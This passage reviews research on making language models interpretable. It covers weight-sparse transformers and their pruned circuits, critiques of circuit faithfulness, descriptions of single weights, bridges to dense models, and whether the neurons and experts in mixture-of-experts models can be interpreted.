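The units in these circuits, called nodes in the paper, are very small. A node is a neuron, a single coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values, or a layer's read from or write to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

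The OpenAI team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. In one, it decides whether a variable should be followed by ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable is a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform the task with all other nodes held at their average value over the pretraining text.

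Instead of ranking nodes by attribution, they learned a number τ for each one. The node keeps its usual activation if τ is positive and takes its average if not. Training adjusts these numbers to minimize

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

The backward pass uses a smoothed slope for this on-off switch, as in JumpReLU training. After training, a search finds how many nodes the circuit needs to reach a target loss, usually 0.15, or about 86 percent probability on the right answer. A final step rescales and shifts the circuit's output scores, because pruning often leaves them badly calibrated.

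Learned pruning found much smaller circuits than attribution did. It also took much more work, because tuning the settings required 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

### Smaller circuits

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with similar pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

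For a model of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights meant smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gave smaller circuits and better predictions. Doubling the width, for example, halves the average number of connections per neuron and allows many more possible arrangements of those connections. More training text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a better-trained sparse model isn't necessarily easier to interpret.

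Sparse weights also avoid the interference weights that Turner and colleagues found between transcoder latents. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this the method's big advantage. If no path of nonzero weights connects two units, they can't affect each other, and nobody has to decide whether a small connection is real or noise.

### Closing a string

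The simplest circuit that the OpenAI team studied closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The model has to end the string with `")` if it began with `("` and with `')` if it began with `('`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer do most of the preparation. One detects quotation marks of either kind, and the other distinguishes between them. In simplified numbers, their activations are:

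| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| (" | 1 | 1 |
| (' | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark and copies its type to the last token. A positive value makes a double quotation mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

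The query is only approximately constant. Fixing it at one value on all pretraining text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. The constant therefore accounts for about 82 percent of the query's contribution to the loss, and the variation must be useful on some other text.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, only 9 of which belong to this circuit. Only some nodes have the same meaning throughout the pretraining text. Still, 41 edges is very few compared with the 1,536 of a single neuron in GPT-2 Small. The team hopes that circuits like this one could eventually be found without choosing a task first.

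### Counting brackets, and how to fool the counter

Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The embedding of an opening bracket activates three channels of the stream, and a head in layer 2 combines them into a bracket detector. This head attends almost equally to every token, so its output is the average of the detector over the text so far. A head in layer 4 then promotes a double closing bracket if this average is above a threshold.

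An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.075:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ] (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] (right) |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] (wrong) |

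Both mistakes occurred in the full, unpruned model. On longer lists, its errors closely tracked the activation of the channel that carries the average. This is much better evidence for the circuit than a low loss on the original task, because the circuit predicted failures that were not used to find it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they count in a similar way, though they could fail for other reasons.

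The diagram of this circuit is less complete than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The simplified account also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges.

A third circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day to interpret, and the team chose them because they looked simple.

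### A nonsense task with 30 nodes

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the method with two-layer models trained on short English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and a simplified version of IOI. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Many of the circuits were easy to read, but further tests showed that they often didn't match what the model was doing.

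Pruning could find a circuit even for a nonsensical task. In the ordinary pronoun task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he". Drori changed the right answer to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes gave these answers with more than 95 percent accuracy. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. But the small size of a 30-node circuit for a real task of this kind would not be evidence that the model contained it.

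A circuit could also leave out an important attention pattern. In the pronoun task, one head in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the only value nodes left after pruning were active on names and nearly silent elsewhere. Someone reading the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend specifically to the name.

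Some nodes changed their role when the rest of the model was missing. In one IOI circuit, a node was active on the last token only if the first person mentioned in the sentence was female, and it helped choose the pronoun. In the full model, its activation on that token didn't depend on that person.

Different pruning runs also found circuits that used different rules. The training prompts were sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore choose the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. Only prompts with two people of the same gender distinguish between these rules. The full model was right on 81 percent of such prompts, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran pruning with 100 random seeds and kept the 77 circuits that reached the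 target loss. Many of these were almost always wrong on the same-gender prompts.

Part of the problem comes from the normalization step, which divides the stream by its length. Suppose many nodes together write 10 in the direction of the right answer, and the whole stream has a length of 100. After normalization, the right answer gets 0.1. A circuit that keeps one of these nodes might write only 1 in that direction, but if its stream has a length of 2, the right answer gets 0.5. The circuit then looks more decisive than the full model because removing so many other nodes has shortened the stream.

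Holding the divisor at its value in the full model prevents this. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalized better to same-gender prompts in one sparse model but worse in a smaller one, so the normalization step is not the whole explanation.

### Is the fault in the pruning or the training?

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. This seems right, because all four tests examine how a circuit relates to the model that contains it, and the same pruning method could produce misleading circuits in a dense model.

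The claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller also depends on pruning. Pruning both models with the same method doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since it might distort one more than the other. Drori therefore suggests finding a better test of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then comparing the models again. The string and bracket circuits have better support than the average over 20 tasks, because the OpenAI team checked its descriptions of those circuits with further interventions and, for the bracket circuit, with new inputs to the full model.

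The choice of ablation may have made this worse. Drori replaced missing activations with zero because this gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their averages. He later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One person who replied had generally found that zero ablation gave larger circuits.

The OpenAI paper already acknowledged that its circuits fail a stricter test, in which the omitted nodes take values from other pretraining texts. It argued that replacing those nodes with averages was unlikely to make a circuit look better than it was. Drori's results are a reason to doubt this, although they use zero ablation and come from other models.

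In another reply, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition said they had seen similar problems there and blamed omitted nodes whose effects cancel. The researcher recommended VPD's remedy, which is to search for the most damaging ablations.

A third person compared the results to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can learn a task well. Someone objected that these subnetworks still need training, whereas earlier work had found masks that solve vision tasks in networks with random weights and no further training. The third person accepted this. A subnetwork found by searching a random network can still have a structure that tells us something about its function, just as the shape of a screw tells us something about its purpose even if we found it by searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal.

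*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) applies learned pruning masks to image classifiers with two safeguards. The normalization step divides by at least as much as in the full model, so it can't amplify what remains after pruning. The masks are also trained to reproduce the full model's decisions instead of the correct labels. The second safeguard would rule out the nonsense task, since the full model never gives those answers.

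### Describing single weights

Pruning starts with a task, so it can't show what a unit does on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did without tasks and asked when a single weight matters anywhere in text like the model's training data. They tested weights from the MLP layers of four models:

1. Set one weight to zero and find the positions where the model's predictions change most.
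2. Show these positions, with some surrounding text, to a language model and ask it for up to 100 short Python functions that pick them out.
3. Restore the weight only where a function is true, and measure how much of the damage to the loss this undoes. Then restore it only where the function is false.
4. Keep the function with the best score and test it on new text.

A weight passes if restoring it at positions where the function is true undoes at least 75 percent of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undoes no more than 25 percent. The function may be true at no more than half of all positions, because otherwise a function that is always true would score perfectly on the first measure. One weight in OpenAI's model mattered almost entirely on the words "import" and "from". Restoring it on those words undid all the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid none.

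| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most reliable, because many dense weights passed once by luck and failed on further samples. The conference abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives higher figures, 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which match the results for a single new sample.

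Single weights in dense models usually have tiny effects, which makes their scores noisy. Some of the gap could therefore reflect the size of the effects rather than how easy they are to describe. But the sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. About a quarter of the sparse models' most important weights passed reliably. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

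Even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the great majority of weights are easy to explain if we include the zeros, but this is true of any model that is nearly all zeros. Their method may miss some weights that have a clear role, because its functions mostly test one token or its immediate neighbours and can't easily express an idea such as "inside an unfinished string" or "refers to a person".

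A description that passes covers when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Still, it can be more precise than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in OpenAI's model was active on numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights had separate descriptions, including some for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### The price of sparse training

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Ordinary software multiplies by every entry in a weight matrix, including the zeros, even when only one entry in 1,000 is nonzero.

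Zero weights are hard to skip on graphics chips, which are fastest when they multiply large solid blocks of numbers. Scattered nonzero entries break up these blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the circuits designed for blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its other circuits. Training takes further computation because the optimizer needs updates for the zero weights to determine which should become nonzero again, and because the model is dense or nearly dense early on.

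The OpenAI team also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as an unsolved problem. Sheng and Fu's transformers, which predict steps in simple proofs, have about 416 million weights. In the sparse versions, 10 to 75 percent of these are nonzero, so even the sparsest has roughly 42 million nonzero weights. But each version learned only nine artificial tasks, so these models don't show that the method works for a language model of that size.

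The OpenAI team doesn't expect anyone to train leading models this way. It mainly hopes to build a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3 (2020) and look for the same mechanisms in larger dense models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways to reduce the compute needed, either by making this kind of training more efficient or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

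### Bridges to a dense model

Bridges are an early attempt at the second approach. The OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder f, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder g, which translates them back:

f(dense activations) ≈ sparse activations

g(sparse activations) ≈ dense activations

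A bridge is therefore much like a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the channels of another working model, the sparse one. The sparse model's weights connect latents at different layers.

Training also runs mixtures of the two models, because accurate translation isn't enough to make them compute things in the same way. In some runs, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model does the rest. In others, the sparse model goes first. Training penalizes the KL divergence between each mixture's output and the dense model's. Counting attention and MLP separately, two four-layer models have eight layers each, which allows 256 mixtures, but training covers only the roughly 16 that switch models once.

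The team tested the bridges by steering the dense model. They chose a channel in the sparse model that distinguished single from double quotation marks, and calculated how its activation would change if the string had opened with the other mark. They multiplied this change by the channel's direction in the decoder and added the result to the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

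In the other test, they changed a channel that was active on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which end in a colon. After "return True", the dense model became more likely to add a colon instead of starting a new line, but the effect was weaker.

These tests show that a bridge can translate a single feature well enough to control a small dense model, but not that the dense model computes the feature with the same circuit. Steering with the difference between the dense model's average activations on the two kinds of string might have worked just as well, without a sparse model. Ablating the corresponding steps in both models and comparing the effects would be a more direct test of whether the circuits match. Drori also trained sparse models with bridges but didn't use the bridges in any of the experiments.

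The OpenAI team suggests training a bridged model only on text about one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take much less compute than covering everything a large model can do.

### Making an existing model sparse

Making an already trained model sparse would take even less compute. Yan and colleagues do this by factoring the weights. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of tokens that each attention head attends to. They add a gate between every pair of positions, which is open with a probability that depends on the head's query and key. They then train the model further to minimize the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a limit.

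GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention connections, far fewer than one per position in an average head, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the sparser models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between heads and MLP layers. Draye and colleagues could also tell more easily which heads carried an edge in an attribution graph, a problem that transcoders leave unsolved.

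This method works on much larger models than any yet trained sparsely from scratch, but it simplifies only the movement of information between tokens. The weights of the attention and MLP layers stay dense, so explaining what each layer in a circuit computes still requires some other unit.

Removing weights from a trained model doesn't necessarily simplify its circuits. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from vision transformers, which classify images, then finetuned the models to recover some of the lost accuracy. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated groups. But at equal fidelity, the circuits for individual classes had slightly more nodes than before. In the main model, these circuits had averaged 15.0 percent of all nodes, and they grew by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

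The circuits did contain about 3 and 9 times fewer weights at the two levels of sparsity, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. This result doesn't contradict the OpenAI results, because it concerns image models with 10 to 30 percent of their weights left, not language models with 0.1 percent. It does show that the number of edges can fall sharply without reducing the number of units a reader has to understand.

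## Sparse activations, experts and other modular architectures

Instead of limiting a model's connections, training can limit how many of its units are active at once.

### Wide layers with eight active neurons

Korznikov and colleagues did this in the Sparse Transformer, a five-layer model with a 256-dimensional residual stream, trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = Vₒᵤₜ TopK(ReLU(Vᵢₙ x))

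where TopK keeps only the K largest activations, as in an autoencoder. Apart from constant terms, a TopK transcoder has the same form. But this layer is part of the model from the start, so there is no original layer that it could fail to match.

A layer has 256 × M neurons, where M is the width multiplier. The researchers trained 35 models, with seven values of M from 1 to 64 and with K set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. The loss roughly follows

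loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

The main model has M = 32 and K = 8, so 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active on a token. The formula gives a loss of 1.696 × 0.877 × 0.969 ≈ 1.44, and the measured loss was 1.466. It also implies that going from K = 64 to K = 8 at this width raises the loss by about 0.044 nats, and that making the layers 2.3 times as wide would offset this. The 2.3 is a rough estimate, because the formula's error for the main model, 0.025 nats, is more than half of that increase. Matching a fully dense model took even more width, with the main model needing eight times as many neurons to reach about the same loss as a dense model with M = 4.

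Width and sparsity together also cause dead neurons, as they do in autoencoders. Even with inactive neurons restarted every 1,000 steps, 3.5 percent were dead in the main model and 22.9 percent in the model with M = 64 and K = 8.

To test whether people could describe the neurons, the researchers had a language model describe 100 of them and then use each description to distinguish ten passages that activated the neuron from ten that didn't. Accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model, compared with 0.605 for the dense model of equal loss and 0.667 for a dense model of equal width, so the improvement comes mainly from sparsity, not width. The test may somewhat favour the sparse model. Its neurons are inactive on almost all text, so a passage that doesn't activate a neuron is usually about something unrelated.

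The circuits are small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Setting all but eleven neurons to zero preserved 96 percent of this probability, and removing only those eleven left 20 percent. Some respond to words such as "for" and "something", some represent the character's hunger, and later ones promote "eat". Reversing and amplifying the hunger neuron made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

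Over 16 prompts, the median circuit needed 12 neurons to preserve 95 percent of the probability, excluding one prompt for which 50 weren't enough. Not all of these circuits were necessary. Three neurons preserved 96 percent of the probability of "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing them left about 90 percent, so other neurons can evidently support the same prediction. The circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they don't explain how attention moves information about the hunger to the end of the sentence.

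An earlier attempt at sparser activations used a softer limit. Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* replaced the usual nonlinearity with SoLU, which multiplies each activation by its softmax across the layer. The post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* gives the formula:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

This turns (4, 1, 1) into about (3.64, 0.05, 0.05), so one strong neuron suppresses the others, while (2, 2, 2) becomes (0.67, 0.67, 0.67). More neurons looked interpretable in blinded tests, but Anthropic also found signs that SoLU was "hiding" other features and making them harder to interpret. SoLU leaves small activations, such as 0.05, that are easy to overlook, whereas TopK sets them to zero.

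### Testing other methods on known units

The Sparse Transformer's neurons can also serve as a reference for testing methods that look for units in dense models. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the output of the model's third MLP layer, and a transcoder to predict that output from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 latents with 8 active, like the layer. The researchers then found the latent most similar to each neuron's output vector.

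The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, while the best of 8,192 random directions would score roughly 0.24. The transcoder also scored higher with 4 or 16 active latents, and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka training. The autoencoder's failure is notable because the layer's output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list, as the method assumes. A transcoder has to predict which neurons will be active from the layer's input, which seems to rule out some convenient but wrong directions. Its typical match is still far from exact, since a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

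In the second experiment, they trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Whenever a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 percent of the dense layer's average activation. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of what a dense neuron represented. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", time expressions after "upon", and "again" or "in" after "together". The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

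This shows that compression can produce arbitrary-looking mixtures in a layer trained on natural language, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary dense models. Cammarata argues that a network with too few neurons learns fewer, more general features, but this dense layer couldn't do that because it had to reproduce all 8,192 sparse neurons. The dense model of equal loss also has 1,024 neurons per layer, but it could learn its own features. Its low description score suggests that its neurons are also hard to interpret, but not that they are the same kind of mixture.

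### How a mixture of experts works

Many of the strongest models already have sparse activations of another kind. According to Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures were all mixtures of experts. For each token, the router in a layer gives every expert (a small MLP) a score, converts the scores to weights, and runs only the k experts with the highest scores:

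g = softmax(Rx)

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here R is the router's matrix, with one row per expert. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2, the output is 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x).

A mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which each expert is a block of neurons and most blocks are switched off for any given token. A researcher can therefore use either the neurons or the experts as units. Experts are appealing because there are few of them. OLMoE, a small open model, has 16 layers with 64 experts each, and each layer uses 8 of them per token.

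Toy models give some reason to expect less superposition in experts than in dense networks. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, repeated the compression experiments of Elhage and colleagues with 100 features and 20 dimensions, either in one dense network or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, each dimension held fewer features. Features in different experts can interfere with each other only when both experts are active.

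The dense network had a somewhat lower reconstruction error, though the gap narrowed with more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean having less superposition. This doesn't guarantee interpretable neurons, because features can be perpendicular to each other without lining up with individual neurons.

### Are whole experts readable?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (April 2026) reported in *The Expert Strikes Back* that both the neurons and the experts of large language models were easier to interpret than dense layers. They trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code, from only a few neurons. Classifiers using a single neuron often scored close to perfect on experts but poorly on dense models. OLMoE outscored a dense model from the same family with seven times as many active parameters. Models that used a smaller share of their experts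 per token did better still.

Some of this advantage may come from how the experts were tested. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any expert in any layer, and tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, so each concept had 1,024 chances to score well, each on a different selection of tokens. If 95 percent of an expert's tokens are examples of the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found.) Rebalancing the examples after the router's selection would prevent this. In the k-means comparison, inneratom-ai raised a similar concern about neurons in mixture models.

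They then had a language model label hundreds of experts, based on the 20 passages in which each expert added the longest vector to the residual stream. Most labels described narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or completing chemical suffixes, rather than broad subjects. A second model used each label to distinguish ten passages in which that expert was active from ten in which other experts were active. Most labels got an F1 score above 0.8.

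To test the labels further, they took 30 OLMoE experts and wrote sentences in which each expert, according to its label, should be active on one word and promote another. The expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the second word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80 percent of the time. But OLMoE's router chooses only 8 of 64 experts for each token, so it would leave out an average expert 87.5 percent of the time anyway, and being among the top eight contributors means little more than being chosen. The labels seem to predict routing, but the experiment is weaker evidence of what the experts contribute.

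Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *RouterInterp* (October 2026). For each expert in one layer each of OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 autoencoder latents that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They then sorted the descriptions of all the latents into about 50 groups by meaning. On average, an expert's 20 latents fell into 11 of these groups, compared with 16.6 if the groups were random. One expert was active on both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

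A count of 11 doesn't by itself prove that experts combine unrelated things, since a specialist in medicine could easily have latents in separate groups for drugs, anatomy and hospitals. The more convincing evidence is that the labels from April did badly on a harder test. Lasy and colleagues used 15 passages with tokens routed to the expert and 85 without, and a stricter judge. They compared those labels with their own descriptions, which a language model wrote after seeing examples for each of an expert's 45 most predictive latents:

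| Method | F1, OLMoE | F1, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Labels made by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Descriptions based on 45 latents | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Half of the passages in the April test were positive, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67, which makes 0.8 much less impressive. The April passages were also the ones where the expert had its largest effect, whereas the new ones only had to include a token routed to it. As with neurons, a short label can fit a unit's strongest activity and miss most of the rest. However, the retest didn't include Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the sparsest routing and the best scores in April.

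Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why unrelated topics would share an expert. Topics that rarely occur together can use the same weights without much interference. Training also usually includes a load-balancing loss, which penalizes sending too many tokens to the same experts. If a batch covers only a few topics, the model has to spread each topic's tokens over many experts.

Load balancing can also make experts less distinct by sending them overlapping sets of tokens, as Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*. They finetuned existing mixture models with two extra losses, one that pushes the outputs of the chosen experts closer to perpendicular and one that makes the routing weights less uniform. This reduced the overlap by up to 45 percent and improved benchmark scores. Overlap is a different problem from polysemanticity, since two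 experts could receive entirely different tokens and each still handle ten unrelated topics. Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as evidence that experts are polysemantic.

The results for neurons and for experts are compatible. An expert that processes both C code and text about herbs may have separate neurons for each, in which case the neurons are the better units for interpretation.

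### Paths through several layers

Ye and colleagues agree that single experts are polysemantic and propose using a token's path instead, meaning the sequence of top-scoring experts across several layers. Their argument starts from the fact that the router's choice of experts in a layer depends only on the projection of the residual stream onto the span of the rows of its weight matrix R. With 32 experts, that span has at most 32 dimensions.

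In six models, the visible part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99 percent of the time, but the next layer's only about 35 percent of the time. The invisible part predicted the next layer's expert 65 to 75 percent of the time. Each router therefore uses different information, and a sequence of coarse choices can separate tokens that any single choice would group together. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, a colon took different paths through the experts in a Python type annotation, before a list and in a time of day.

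In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that took the same path through layers 8 to 16 often had related meanings in different languages. One group contained "Adidas", "McDonald" and the Chinese name for Lenovo. But nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, and dividing tokens this finely would probably produce coherent groups even if routing did not reflect meaning. When the researchers instead clustered the part of the residual stream that is invisible to the router, at least 95 percent of the groups were also interpretable, but nearly all of them repeated a single token. Ten examples from such a group contained 1.1 different tokens on average, compared with 4.3 for the visible part. This difference, rather than the coherence of the groups, is the evidence that routing reflects meaning or function.

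A path is a useful label for a token's role, but it works poorly as a unit for a circuit because its experts also belong to a vast number of other paths. Removing one path therefore affects others.

### Experts designed for interpretability

If experts are polysemantic because there are too few of them, one remedy is to have many more. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built a model with 262,144 experts per layer by combining 512 first halves with 512 second halves:

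Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

The number of weights therefore grows only with the square root of the number of experts. Park and colleagues report that they could manipulate the model's knowledge of particular subjects and languages without harming its general performance. But the experts overlap, because 512 of them share each first half. Some experts also seem less specific than their labels. One labelled "chemical compounds" responded to the O in "HClO", but also to the F in "Formula F2", which seems to be the name of a recipe in a text about nutrition.

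*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) goes further and reduces each expert to a single input direction and a single output direction. It calls these experts "monosemantic by construction", but a single output direction can still mix several concepts, and only 15 percent of the experts were specialists in a recognizable category, such as time, geography or finance.

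*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoE-X, which keeps ordinary experts but makes the activations inside them sparser. It uses ReLU neurons and a router that favours experts likely to have few active neurons. The router estimates the share of an expert's neurons that will be positive by treating the expert's weights as random draws from a normal distribution. If the neurons' estimated values before the ReLU have a standard deviation of 1, about 16 percent should be positive when the mean is −1, or about 325 of an expert's 2,048 neurons, and half should be positive when the mean is 0.

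They tested the design on models trained to predict chess moves, where the state of the board provides known features. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons recover the whole board:

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, standard nonlinearity | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
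| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU and Monet, both designed for interpretability, did worse than the plain dense model. The ordinary mixture achieved almost all of MoE-X's gain in coverage. That gain may partly reflect the number of neurons, since Yang and colleagues matched the models on active parameters. The ordinary mixture and MoE-X have 16,384 neurons per layer, four times as many as the dense model, so each property is more likely to have a good detector among them. The ordinary mixture also achieved just over half of MoE-X's gain in reconstruction. Most of the rest comes from the ReLU neurons, which reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

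### Starting from a dense model

For someone who already has a dense model, the main question is whether it can be converted:

| Design | Starting point | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | New model | Eight times as many neurons for about the same loss |
| SoLU | New model | Little or none |
| Monet, 4.1 billion parameters | New model | Average benchmark score of 0.511, against 0.520 for a dense model of similar size |
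| MoE-X, chess | Dense model, trained further | None visible in the loss |
| MoE-X, small language model | New model | Perplexity of 19.4 on web text, against 18.4 for an ordinary mixture |
| Sparse attention after training | Dense model, trained further | Loss higher by 0.02 to 0.04 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the CE loss, so MoE-X increases the loss by about 0.06 nats. The increase isn't consistent, since a larger version had a lower perplexity than the ordinary mixture on the same text. The last row is for the method of Draye and colleagues, which leaves the MLP layers dense.

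The chess version of MoE-X shows that a mixture of experts can start from a dense model's weights. But further training can change how the model works, so a circuit in the mixture isn't necessarily a circuit in the dense model. A dense model could similarly be converted to a Sparse Transformer by training wide TopK layers to imitate its MLP layers. Those layers would be transcoders, with the same reconstruction errors and the same doubts about whether their latents are the dense model's own units.
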